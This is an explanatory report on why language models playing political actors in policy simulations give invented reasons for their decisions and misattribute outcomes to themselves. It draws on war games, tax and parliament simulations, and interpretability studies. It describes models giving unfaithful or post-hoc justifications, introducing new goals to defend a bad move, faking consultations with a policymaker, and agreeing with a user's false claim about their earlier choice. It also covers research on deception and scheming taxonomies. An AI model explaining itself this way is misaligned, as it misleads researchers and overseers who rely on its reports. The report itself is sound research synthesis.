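# Why language models invent justifications and claim credit when they play political actors

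## How a language model is made to play a political actor

A policy simulation is a computer model of a society, an economy or a crisis in which a language model makes the decisions of one or more political actors. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given; ChatGPT runs on one. Modellers used to treat government as an outside force that changed the simulation's settings in predefined ways. Some now describe a political office in ordinary prose and let a language model write what the office-holder does. Zeng, Brown and colleagues did this for a simulated tax authority in *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (2025).

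Studies give models different political roles. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a parliament of model-played legislators, along with voters, lobby groups and a bureau that bargains over its budget. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three commercial models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games.

In both, the models explain their decisions as they go; Payne's games alone produced about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning. These explanations are a large part of the appeal of using language models, since a fixed rule doesn't provide any. But a model may give a reason that played no part in its decision, or take credit for a recovery that something else in the simulation caused. Readers need to know how a simulation works to tell when either has happened.

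### One turn of a simulation

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulates six fictional countries, each played by a language model, during a 14-day war. Drinkall ran the simulation 90 times to measure how often the models chose to strike civilian targets. The paper prints the prompts in full, which makes the simulation convenient to follow.

The model receives two pieces of text at the start of each day. The first is a role prompt, which tells the model that it is the "decision authority" of a named nation, that it should treat its choices as if real lives depended on them, and that it may take up to three actions a day and send any number of messages. The second is a briefing on the state of the world, with profiles of all six countries, the record of earlier days, the latest changes in each country's resources, and the date.

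That record serves as the model's memory, because a language model used this way keeps nothing from one call to the next. The program must paste anything the model is to "remember" back into the prompt, and the researcher chooses what to include. Drinkall's template includes public actions, private actions in which the nation took part, and the wording of messages, but not the reasons the model gave on earlier days. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026), a simulated mayor's memory similarly holds only case numbers and shutdown levels. When a model in such a setup later explains an old decision, it has no record of its original reason.

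The model now replies in JSON, a format with labelled fields that an ordinary program can read. One field, "reasoning", holds fewer than 30 words. The other lists actions from a fixed catalogue, which ranges from waiting and peace talks to air strikes on a residential city. The program passes on the actions and messages but not the reasoning, so giving a different reason for the same actions would change nothing in the simulated world.

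Finally, in Drinkall's design, a second language model, the "world model", reads everything all six countries did, including their secret moves, and describes the consequences in fewer than 250 words. That description goes into the next morning's briefing. A simulated leader therefore reads about the results of its decisions in another model's account, which reflects some moves the leader cannot see.

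Other designs leave less to a narrator. Onami and colleagues count the votes. Payne computes shifts of territory from the gap between the two sides' levels of escalation. Payne's simulation also adds accidents, replacing a nuclear-level action with a more violent one with a probability of 5 to 15 percent. Some simulations give the model no feedback, so a model that claims credit in one is guessing. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of the field, *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, that this design is common where researchers want to analyse the simulated results, not how well the agents plan.

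### What the model has already written

Order matters within a single reply because the model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Zeng and colleagues describe how each new token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already generated.

Take a reply that consists of a reason and an action. If the reason comes first, the probability of the whole reply is

P(reason | prompt) × P(action | prompt, reason),

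where the bar means "given". If the action comes first, it is

P(action | prompt) × P(reason | prompt, action).

If the model writes its reason after the action, the reason cannot have helped produce the action. A reason written first could have helped, but the action may have been just as probable after a different reason, in which case the written one made no difference.

Some prompts ask for the decision before the reasoning, and others ask for the reasoning first. Onami and colleagues ask their simulated voters in the hypothetical elections for a vote, then a ranking of all seven candidates, then an ideal tax rate, and only then a reason. Drinkall's template lists the reasoning before the actions. Payne goes furthest in putting reasoning first. Each turn has three phases (reflection on the situation, a forecast of the opponent's move, a decision), and the program passes the text of each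 phase word for word to the next. Payne argues that the model therefore cannot "peek ahead" to its decision while it writes its assessment. This is right, but it shows only that the assessment was available when the model made its decision, not that the model used it. Payne's list of what the last phase must produce also puts the choice of action before the "private rationale".

Many recent models, however, write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer that goes into the simulation. Even when a legislator's vote comes first in the answer, it may follow from reasoning that the printed explanation leaves out.

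In Payne's games, both sides see all earlier signals and actions, so a model playing a leader who publicly threatened retaliation on one turn chooses its next move with that threat in its prompt.

### Three claims that can be false

Suppose a model plays a finance minister who has just cut the fuel tax. It might make a false claim about the world, writing "Unemployment has reached 9 percent" when the briefing gave 6. It might make a false claim about the reason for its action, writing "I cut the tax to help poor households" when it makes the same cut in runs where poor households own no cars. Or it might make a false claim about the cause of an outcome, writing "My tax cut ended the recession" when the simulation had a fall in the oil price coming anyway.

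Each claim needs a different check. The simulation's log shows whether the unemployment figure is correct. The stated reason is a claim about the model, so testing it requires varying the prompt to see whether the action changes. Testing the tax cut's effect requires running the simulated economy again without the cut, because that claim is about the economy rather than the model.

A justification is any reason a model gives for an action. An invented justification rests on false claims or gives a reason that played no part in the action. Self-attribution means naming one's own action as the cause of a good or bad outcome, and a credit claim is self-attribution of a good one. Both can be true, as when a minister says that her tax cut ended a recession and it did. Self-serving bias is a pattern, across many such statements, of taking more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones.

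False facts and false reasons are hard to separate in practice, as Onami and colleagues' simulated parliament shows. With each of four models, more than 60 percent of the legislators cited constituency interests, local industry or jobs as important to their vote. Yet district-elected legislators played by Qwen3-14B, a small open model, sided with their constituency only 6 percent of the time when it conflicted with their party. The reason they gave seems to have had no influence on their votes.

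It may not be one. The 60 percent covers all votes, including the many where party and district agreed. The Qwen legislators also followed lobbyists closely. They voted in favour about 90 percent of the time after a briefing from industries that stood to gain, and about 30 percent of the time after one from industries that stood to lose. The lobbyists gave each legislator a figure, often slanted, for the bill's effect on the legislator's own district. A legislator who voted according to that figure could accurately cite the district as the reason even if the figure was false.

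Causes are even harder to identify, because a simulated politician seldom acts alone. In Drinkall's simulation, six countries can take up to 18 actions between them in a day, not counting messages, and a single account describes the consequences of them all. In Payne's, GPT-5.2 twice reached full strategic nuclear war, the top of the escalation ladder, because the accident rule escalated a lower action it had chosen. Only GPT-5.2 was told that this had happened. An opponent that attributed the war to GPT-5.2's resolve would have been wrong, even if its reasoning was sound.

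### What "without prompting" can mean

Models mostly give these justifications because their prompts require them. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a study of geopolitical simulations, the model makes three decisions per round for each of five governments over two rounds. The prompt requires "detailed context" on why it takes each one, which makes 30 justifications in all. Drinkall's JSON includes a reasoning field. Onami and colleagues have legislators explain themselves twice, when they state an initial position and when they vote.

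What can be unprompted is whatever the model adds to the request, and there are degrees of it:

- The prompt asks for a reason, and the model adds a credit claim. Told to explain this month's tax rate, the minister mentions that last month's rate saved the economy.
- The prompt asks only for an action, and the model adds a reason.
- The prompt asks for neither, only for a summary of the month, say, and the model supplies a defence of its record.

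The less a prompt calls for something a model writes, the more that writing reflects the model rather than the instructions. Payne describes the models' assessments of their rivals as "unprompted", but this is loose wording, because the reflection phase requires them to assess the opponent's credibility on every turn. The models may well have added the particular content themselves, such as the thought that a rival will read a signal as weakness and that they can exploit this.

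A role prompt can also supply a reason that nobody asked the model to give. Payne's profile of one leader, Premier Beta, says that he has staked his reputation on challenging the established international order. Gemini, playing him, justified a nuclear demonstration in similar words: "my reputation is built on challenging the established order".

The reply format also limits boasting. A cap of 30 words leaves little room for it, and a reply with no field for reasons leaves none. If the logs of such a simulation contain no credit claims, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't tend to make them.

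### Error, confabulation and lying

When a model writes something false, it could be making an ordinary factual error, confabulating or lying. An ordinary factual error is a slip, such as copying 6 percent as 9. Confabulation, a term from clinical psychology, means producing a false account without intending to deceive and without noticing that it is false. Typically, it fills a gap with something that sounds right. For example, when asked why it cut the tax, the model writes the kind of reason a minister would have. A lie is a falsehood told in order to mislead.

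*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy that helps distinguish these. It defines deception by its effect, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs in the recipient, so the term also covers confabulation. It then places cases on a scale from "behavioural", where misleading output is a by-product of training, to "strategic", where the system selects such output to get something. Calling a case strategic requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and chooses its output on that basis.

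A sentence such as "I cut the tax to help poor households" reads the same whether the model has filled a gap or is hiding a motive. Shi and colleagues look for other evidence, such as whether the falsehoods come and go with the incentive to mislead, or whether the model's internal states encode the truth while its output departs from it. A policy simulation that keeps only the replies provides neither kind of evidence. "Confabulation" is therefore the more cautious word for most of the false reasons in such logs, though using it still assumes there was no intent to mislead, which nobody has tested.

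An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output, and plausible if it sounds as if it does. It can have either quality without the other. For example, "I chose sanctions because they stood first on the list" would make a poor speech but might be faithful. Readers of a simulation log can judge plausibility by eye but not faithfulness, and a model's fluency makes it easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one.

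The taxonomy also sorts deception by subject. A false unemployment figure belongs under "world/system claims" and a false reason under "reasoning and justification". Credit claims have no heading of their own. The "attribution" heading concerns sources of information, such as made-up citations, so credit claims fit best under "world/system claims", though the speaker is part of what they describe.

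Justifications and claims of credit can mislead without stating anything false. Both halves of "I cut the tax, and the recession ended" can be true and still leave the reader with a false belief about the cause. Shi and colleagues call this pragmatic distortion, misleading by framing or emphasis, and list it alongside fabrication and omission. Of the 50 deception benchmarks they surveyed, three touch on it and none focuses on it.

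Deceiving an opponent within a simulation should not be counted as inventing a justification. In Payne's simulation, leaders issue a public signal and choose a private action, and the rules allow the two to differ. A leader who promises restraint and then attacks has deceived the opponent, but may still give the researcher an accurate private rationale for the attack. This report is concerned with justifications that a researcher would take as an account of why the model acted.

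## Recorded cases of invented reasons and misplaced responsibility

### GPT-4 sets a tax on meat

The most detailed case comes from Zeng and colleagues, who had GPT-4 set a tax on meat in a simulation of European land use. They used gpt-4-1106-preview, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. They also published the prompts and examined decisions one by one, so readers can compare GPT-4's explanations with what happened in the simulation.

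In the land-use simulation, CRAFTY, land users compete for plots, and the tax changes how much they gain from producing meat. GPT-4's task was to keep meat supply at its starting level. Zeng and colleagues deliberately made this unrealistically hard. Demand for meat grows for 70 years, and supply rises with it unless the tax limits production. After year 70, demand stops changing, which gives GPT-4 a chance to find the right tax level.

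At each decision GPT-4 picks one of 11 steps, the whole numbers from −5 to +5. A step is a change in the tax, so 0 means leaving the tax where it is, however high that may be. The prompt lists GPT-4's earlier steps and the "average error", which is the mean over recent years of

(target − supply) / target.

A positive error means too little meat and a negative one means too much. At −100 percent, supply is double the target.

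Zeng and colleagues compared six agents, each a different way of making the decision. B1 and B2 are baselines that don't use a language model.

| Agent | How it decides | What happened to meat supply |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Does nothing | Rose to about 2.4 times the target |
| B2 | A genetic algorithm searches for the best sequence of steps | Stayed close to the target, with erratic jumps in the tax |
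| S1.1 | GPT-4 gives its reasoning, then the step | Peaked at 2 to 2.2 times the target, then moved back towards it after year 70 |
| S1.2 | GPT-4 gives the step, then its reasoning | Never came back to the target |
| S2 | Like S1.1, with a summary of its own earlier outputs in the prompt | Met the target through small, gradual steps |
| Q | GPT-4 writes a conversation among five roles, then the step | Missed the target, though by less than S1.2 |

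### Taking the blame for rising demand

Zeng and colleagues looked closely at five decisions by S1.1. Supply started slightly below the target, so GPT-4 cut the tax, beginning with a step of −2. Supply then overshot. GPT-4 wrote that its own earlier decision to cut the tax by three levels had caused this, and it raised the tax by 1. (The paper places the overshoot after "a period of increased taxation", which looks like a slip, since the run opened with cuts.)

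Zeng and colleagues, who could see the whole simulation, attribute the overshoot mainly to rising demand. The B1 baseline supports them, because supply climbs past the target there with no tax changes. The tax cut should still have added something to supply, but measuring how much would take a rerun without it, which they do not report. GPT-4 was probably right that its cut raised supply and wrong about how much that mattered.

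Later, while the oversupply was growing quickly, GPT-4 left the tax unchanged for a while. Its stated reason was that the market needed time to respond to the last increase, of 3. Zeng and colleagues see "strategic foresight" in this, but GPT-4 could just as well have been overestimating the effect of its own measure again, since the oversupply was outgrowing that increase. GPT-4 later raised the tax by as much as 5 in a single step.

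In the next decision, GPT-4 raised the tax by 2 and gave two explanations for the growing oversupply. It correctly said that something outside its data was affecting the market, but it also said that its own earlier tax rises had made the oversupply worse. If that were true, it should have cut the tax.

The figures in the prompt did show taxes and oversupply rising together. But GPT-4 had raised the tax because there was too much meat, and demand kept pushing supply up. Taxes and oversupply would have risen together even if every tax rise had reduced supply a little.

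In both of these mistakes, GPT-4 blamed itself for a bad outcome, even when it suspected that the market was responsible. A minister trying to look good would have blamed the market for an overshoot, so GPT-4 seems to have been overstating its influence rather than simply boasting. It came closest to claiming credit in the last of the five decisions, when it judged that its recent tax rises had been effective and reduced the size of the rises from +5 to +3. That judgment is fairly well supported, because supply moved back towards the target in this run, whereas without a tax it stays at about 2.4 times the target once demand levels off.

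However, the only possible cause in GPT-4's data was its own record of tax steps. The prompt also told it to "assess the impact of previous policies", so the task itself required GPT-4 to attribute results to its own decisions.

In early tests, the prompt included demand figures. *Combined Reply on RC1 and RC2* (2025), Zeng and colleagues' response to the paper's referees, explains that they removed the figures because GPT-4 kept trying to match supply to demand instead of holding supply at the target, even after they added notes to the prompt. Removing the figures also removed the evidence of what was really driving supply, and it didn't fully solve the problem. When GPT-4 explained its rise of 1 after the first overshoot, it again seemed to treat matching demand as its goal, though nobody had asked it to.

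Agent Q, by comparison, did receive demand figures. GPT-4 writes the lines of a policy analyst, a government official, an economist, a meat producers' representative and an environmentalist. In the conversation that Zeng and colleagues print in full, the target is 1. Demand has risen from 1.01 to 1.36 and supply from 0.88 to 1.21, over a period with three small tax cuts. The analyst mentions the growth in demand, but then says the cuts "have stimulated an increase in supply, but not enough to meet demand".

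GPT-4 attributed the extra meat to the tax although a better explanation was available. Here the attribution is closer to a credit claim, because the analyst treats the extra meat as progress even though supply was already 21 percent above the target. Zeng and colleagues write that the analyst "accurately interprets the data", which seems generous.

These cases show that such errors happen, but not how often. The five decisions come from one agent in one scenario, and Zeng and colleagues chose them because they were interesting. They also set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies between runs, to 0, so the results give little evidence of what else GPT-4 might have written.

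### Reasons that do not fit the action

In another error a few lines later in the conversation written by agent Q, the official leans towards "a slight tax incentive to encourage increased production" but announces a step of +1, which is a tax rise. The other four roles then discuss a small rise as if the official had argued for one all along. Supply was above the target, so a rise was the right move, and a modeller who looked only at the number would not have noticed the error.

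The study's best-known example is S1.2, whose prompt is nearly identical to S1.1's but requires the step before the reasoning. At the second decision, meat was in short supply, and GPT-4 raised the tax by 2, which could only make the shortage worse. Its stated justification was that a higher tax would weed out inefficient producers and encourage better technology, and that this would help sustainability in the long term.

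A real minister might well give this reason, but the prompt asks GPT-4 to minimize the gap between supply and target and doesn't mention efficiency or sustainability. GPT-4 introduced a new goal that made a bad move look good. S1.2 gave no reason for some of its other steps.

GPT-4's reply opens with the suggestion that "a moderate tax decrease could be one approach", and the +2 appears only in the next paragraph. S1.2 often ignored the required format, and here some sensible reasoning came before the step, which then contradicted it. The reply is therefore a good example of a reason that doesn't fit the task, but a poor test of whether GPT-4 commits to a step first and then invents an excuse for it.

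The comparison between the two complete runs doesn't depend on this one reply. The only intended difference between S1.1 and S1.2 was the order of output, and S1.2 changed the tax much less consistently and never got supply under control. But this is one pair of agents in one scenario, and an agent that often breaks the format doesn't reliably give its step first.

In a draft, Zeng and colleagues wrote that S1.2 seemed to offer "reasoning in hindsight", and they referred to its "spurious justifications". An anonymous referee, whose comments appear in the *Combined Reply on RC1 and RC2*, objected that the model was only producing the most plausible text to follow a tax increase of 2, not reasoning or justifying anything. Zeng and colleagues agreed that they had made the model sound too human, and neither phrase is in the published paper.

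The objection is fair about the wording, but it makes the practical problem worse. If the explanation is just whatever reads most plausibly after "+2", a researcher can't learn from it why the model chose +2.

GPT-5.2, a much newer model, showed a similar but less clear-cut pattern in Payne's nuclear crisis games. In games without a deadline, it repeatedly wrote that its position was getting worse and that its opponent might read restraint as weakness, then chose restraint again. It lost all of these games against the other two models. In one self-assessment, it wrote that its awareness of the situation was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms".

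Payne counts this as evidence that a model's decisions do not always follow its reasoning. But GPT-5.2 had also written that it wanted to avoid the use of nuclear weapons, and someone with that aim might knowingly accept a loss. S1.2's tax rise has no such explanation, because it worked against the only goal in the prompt. Payne also reports a case where reasoning and decisions matched. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would not escalate beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike, and it never did in any game.

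### Reasons taken from a role

The prompt for the meat tax includes the instruction: "Don't fake interaction with policymaker if there is no interaction yet." GPT-4 was playing an assistant who could consult a policymaker, played by a human operator during testing. According to the *Combined Reply on RC1 and RC2*, each note of this kind addressed a fault that had come up in those tests. GPT-4 had evidently been making up consultations. This fit the role, since a policymaker's assistant would normally have consulted the policymaker.

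A model has much more material to draw on when it plays a real politician. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 vote in place of 710 members of the parliament. They compared the results with 27,770 votes that the members had cast on 47 proposals in 2024.

Each prompt described one member, using either a list of facts such as age, birthplace, country and party, or a summary of the member's Wikipedia article. It also included speeches from the debate, without the speakers' names or parties. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote out its reasoning before voting for, voting against or abstaining.

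The best set-up reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is more accurate. Always guessing the most common vote would have scored 0.666. The models did worst with members on the far left and far right, and the best one almost never abstained.

Kreutner and colleagues saw models get a politician's vote wrong and defend the wrong position with arguments that "contain information directly from the politician's life and sound plausible". They mention this as an ethical risk because someone could use such text to spread false claims about why a politician voted a certain way. In that discussion, they don't say how many of these arguments they found.

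These reasons are false in a different way from the sustainability argument for the meat tax. The model may have based its vote on the biographical detail it cited, but the reasons wrongly imply that the real member did too. The parliament's voting records are enough to disprove that.

Kreutner and colleagues also counted which personal facts appeared in the reasoning of the smaller Llama model. When the prompt gave only a member's name and birthplace, about 20 percent of the replies mentioned the birthplace. When it gave the full list of facts, about 0.1 percent mentioned the birthplace and 51 percent mentioned the national party. Whether the model mentioned a member's birthplace therefore depended largely on which other facts the prompt included.

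The birthplace may still have influenced the vote when the model had little else to go on, so it isn't necessarily an invented reason. Kreutner and colleagues warn against reading the reasoning as a record of how the model decided, but they think the facts in it may still affect the vote that follows.

In another experiment, they had the large Llama model rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side, then ran the votes again. Simulated members of the groups at either end of the political spectrum voted against proposals much more often, while those in the centre hardly changed their votes. This suggests that the speeches in the prompt mattered a good deal to how members at the edges voted, which an explanation citing only a member's life and convictions would leave out. The models gave no written reasons in this experiment, so it can't show whether they would have mentioned the speeches.

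Fictional leaders also come with biographies. In Payne's games, the profile of Premier Beta lists "unpredictable" as a trait and describes his decision style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini 3 Flash, in a game against Claude, wrote on the first turn that this style and its unpredictable behaviour "are tools I use intentionally", although it had not yet taken any action.

The sentence is reasonable as a line for Premier Beta, who is supposed to have a long career behind him, but it did not yet describe anything in Gemini's own play. Gemini did turn out to be erratic. Its actions matched its public signals only half the time, compared with more than 70 percent for the other two models. Payne leaves open whether this was the calculated strategy that Gemini's output described.

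### When the prompt names the cause

Payne's games also show what models write when the program tells them the cause of an event. The accident rule escalated a model's action in 86 percent of the games, and each time the program told only that model about the accident.

In the passages that Payne quotes, all three models correctly describe these events as accidents. Claude expressed concern that one "may have revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate". GPT-5.2 treated one as an opportunity because its opponent "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably". Gemini planned to exploit an accident that had probably made it look "more risk-prone than I actually am". The models were willing to let an opponent credit them with boldness they hadn't shown, but they did not claim it in their private reasoning.

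GPT-4 did much worse with the meat tax, where nothing in the prompt named the real cause. The missing information may explain the difference, but Payne's models are also far more recent. The quotations are only a handful of illustrations, so the same models may have misdescribed accidents elsewhere.

Accidents can also mislead people who read the logs. On turn 19 of one game, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The result was all-out nuclear war. Payne attributes this war and one other to the accident rule in the main text, but writes in three footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full-scale war in both games.

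The main text gives the more detailed account, which suggests that it is right. In that case, GPT-5.2 fairly summarized the attack it had chosen, and the accident rule caused the destruction that followed. If the footnotes are right instead, GPT-5.2's description was grossly false. Payne's data record the chosen action and any accident for every turn, so anyone with the log can check which version is correct.

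## The view that reasons are composed after the fact

One explanation for many of these cases is that the model has no record of why it acted. When prompted for a reason, it writes the one that best fits the role, the situation and the action already in the text. The referee who objected that GPT-4 was only producing plausible text to follow "+2" held a version of this view.

If this view is right, the model is in much the same position as an outsider reading a log of its actions. It can guess at its motives and will sometimes be correct, but its mistakes should be predictable. Its explanation should leave out any influence that nobody would think of as a reason, and should follow the record of what it did even if someone has altered that record. Experimenters have tested both predictions on models, using methods psychologists first developed for people.

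### People who explain choices they did not make

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. In their best-known experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. They cited differences in quality instead. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain such choices using common ideas about what makes a product attractive, which an onlooker could apply just as well.

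Split-brain patients provide a more striking example. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to his right. He then pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The shovel matched the snow scene, which his left hemisphere had not seen. He explained the choice by saying that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

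In a choice-blindness experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) had people choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. When Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed more often, catching between a third and a half of the reversals, but some defended the opposite of what they had said.

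In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with pairs of AI-written answers. Fifty people chose the better answer in each pair and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page that asked for the explanation showed the answer they had rejected, and they objected in only 9 percent of these.

Wu also had the explanations sorted by content, which makes the result less clear-cut. Only 21 percent drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5 percent fitted the answer the person had really chosen, so some memory of it remained, and 35.5 percent were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). People can therefore miss a swap without inventing a reason for the swapped answer, and the same caution applies to the experiments on models.

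### Influences that the explanation leaves out

The first well-known test of this kind on language models was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. This and similar cues pulled the models towards wrong answers, reducing accuracy by as much as 36 percent across 13 tasks. The models' explanations argued for the wrong answers on their merits and systematically failed to mention the cue.

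Those models are very old now, and the experimenters had planted the cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting a cue. They asked questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The highest rate among the commercial models was 13 percent. They also have preliminary evidence that the models lean towards yes or no on certain questions and then argue for the answer they were going to give anyway.

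Most policy simulations ask only one question. Readers would not notice from one answer that the reasons were composed after the fact, because each argument reads well by itself. A simulated legislator who votes for a tax rise and explains why might also have voted for a tax cut and defended it equally well.

In both studies the models wrote their reasoning before their answer. "After the fact" therefore has to include cases where the reasoning comes first but something else has already settled the answer. Asking for the reason first, as Drinkall and Payne do, does not rule this out. However, the highest rate of inconsistency was 13 percent, so even the least consistent model was consistent on most pairs of questions.

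### A secret choice that was never made

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether a model that reports an earlier choice must have made one. A program gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and answer only "DONE". The program filled in "DONE" itself and later asked which option the model had chosen.

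The argument rests on how these models work. The text so far fixes the internal state of the network, and the text was the same in every run. The model cannot have been holding a 3 in one run and a 7 in another, because nothing distinguished the two runs. Its answer is a draw from

P(option | list, instruction, "DONE", question),

and this distribution only comes into play once the question is there. The answers were in fact spread over all ten options.

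A second version of the game makes it unlikely that the shared state contained the same choice every time. In that version the prompt named the secret choice ("Your secret choice for this game is index 8"), and the models later put about 99.9 percent of their probability on that option. If they had settled on an option by themselves, their answers should have been similarly concentrated.

The models could stick to a secret choice once the text contained one. When Shkolnikov let a model draw an option and left the result in the conversation, its later answers agreed with that option about 99 percent of the time. When the model had to complete a sentence beginning "I chose index N because", it justified whichever number had been drawn. In another version, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, and the models repeated that reason. The same model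 can therefore repeat a reason from the text or compose one that isn't there, and the explanation looks the same in both cases.

This is a problem for simulations whose leaders are supposed to have private plans. If a model writes on day 9 that its restraint on day 3 was part of a long-term plan, it can only be reporting that plan if it wrote it down on day 3 and the program kept it in the prompt. Drinkall's program doesn't keep the reasoning, so any such statement in that simulation is a reconstruction from the list of past actions. Similarly, a model that can reason before answering "DONE" could write its choice in its reasoning, but it could only report that choice later if the program kept the reasoning in the prompt.

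Models can still have strong leanings before they write anything. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-70B vague prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", 50 times each. The base version, a text predictor not yet trained as an assistant, wrote about a much wider range of topics. The chat version kept returning to the same few, so its topic was in effect settled before its first word.

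This is compatible with Shkolnikov's result, because such a leaning is the same in every run, and a model has little reason to prefer one arbitrary number over another. But it means a simulated minister could lean towards sanctions from the start. If the model later writes that it favoured sanctions all along, the claim may be true even though the model never wrote that preference down.

### Telling a model that it chose the other option

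In Wu's second experiment, 15 models, none of them among the current leading models, each compared 200 pairs of answers, chose one from each pair and explained the choice. In the next message, Wu told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger.

Nine of the 15 models nearly always corrected the mistake, accepting it in at most 1.5 percent of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent. Wu then reran the experiment with the reasoning removed from the first reply, leaving only the choice. Acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one, while six models still almost always corrected the mistake. The surge "from near-zero to over 50%" described in Wu's abstract occurred in only one model, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

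The models that accepted a swap gave the kind of reasons people give. In an example from Wu's pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first chose response B, saying that B tried to steer the discussion towards a solution and calling A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user said it had chosen A, it wrote that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and that B went off on a confusing tangent. Models accepted swaps more readily when their first preference was weak, which Wu defined as disagreeing with the human raters' choice.

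This may not be confabulation. The model's real choice was still in the conversation in every version, so a model that accepted the swap either failed to use that information or went along with the user. It is quite possible that it went along, because the user asks for arguments in favour of a particular response and models learn to supply what users ask for. In a separate condition, when the user said openly that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model gave way in 91.4 percent of cases.

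For someone reading the log, it may not matter much whether the model has lost track of its choice or is being agreeable, since either way it presents a newly written argument as the reason for something it did earlier. But most of the models usually corrected the record, which counts against the simplest version of the view, that a model defends whatever anyone attributes to it. The test without reasoning is the closest to a policy simulation, where the record often lists only actions, and even in that test only some of the models got worse.

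### What a model can recover about its earlier states

A model can consult more than the visible text, although the argument so far has assumed otherwise. As it reads, it computes intermediate results for each token, called activations, and it can use some of these when it writes later tokens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic first published in 2025, tested whether Claude models use their activations to tell what they meant to say.

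Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in Claude's reply with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said it was an accident, which was a fair description.

Lindsey then changed Claude's internal activations, which no reader of the conversation could have seen. Lindsey recorded the network's activity when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words, which gave a pattern that represents bread. When Lindsey added this pattern while Claude read the sentence, before the planted reply, Claude was significantly less likely to call the word an accident and would instead say that it had meant to say "bread".

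The conversation was word for word the same with and without the added pattern, so a model that judged its intentions only by rereading the text would have had no basis for answering differently. The pattern had no similar effect when Lindsey added it after the planted word, while Claude was reading the question about it. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on the state of the network before the word appeared, which shows some access to earlier states.

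However, when Claude accepted the word, it also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one of the two printed examples, the explanation was plausible and Claude gave it confidently. In the other, it was so odd that Claude backed away from it. The true cause in both cases was that Lindsey had planted the word and the apparent intention to say it. Claude could check whether the word matched what it had been about to say, but it had no way to find out why the word had come to mind.

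G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B and showed that the model runs it only when the prompt asks for it. They had the model answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Between the answer and the report, they overwrote the activations stored for the question. When they replaced those for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", the model could deny having written an answer it had written freely. It also did the reverse, accepting as its own an opening about haggis that the experimenters had inserted.

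In these experiments, the models recover a word or a topic, which is much less than the reason for a decision, and Lindsey stresses that they usually failed to do even that. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a somewhat later model, Claude Opus 4.5, by inserting text that contradicted its settled preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. When they asked, it recognized that the text wasn't its own in only 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where they had put it. It never disowned text it had written.

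Role-play may reduce a model's access to its earlier states. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detect patterns added to their activations best when speaking as an assistant. G. and Lindsey likewise found that the signs of a model recognizing its own text were strongest in its default assistant character. If this carries over to political roles, a model playing a head of state has less access to its earlier states than Claude had in Lindsey's experiment.

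In many simulations, a model asked to explain an earlier decision can't return to the state it was in when it made that decision. A network computes the same activations when it reads the same text again, so a model in one long conversation can in principle return to its state before an earlier decision. But a simulation like Drinkall's starts each day with a newly assembled prompt. The list of past actions may show that the model ordered an air strike on day 4, but the prompt doesn't reproduce the text the model was reading when it gave the order, so the model can't recover the state that went with it.

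### Political decisions over many turns

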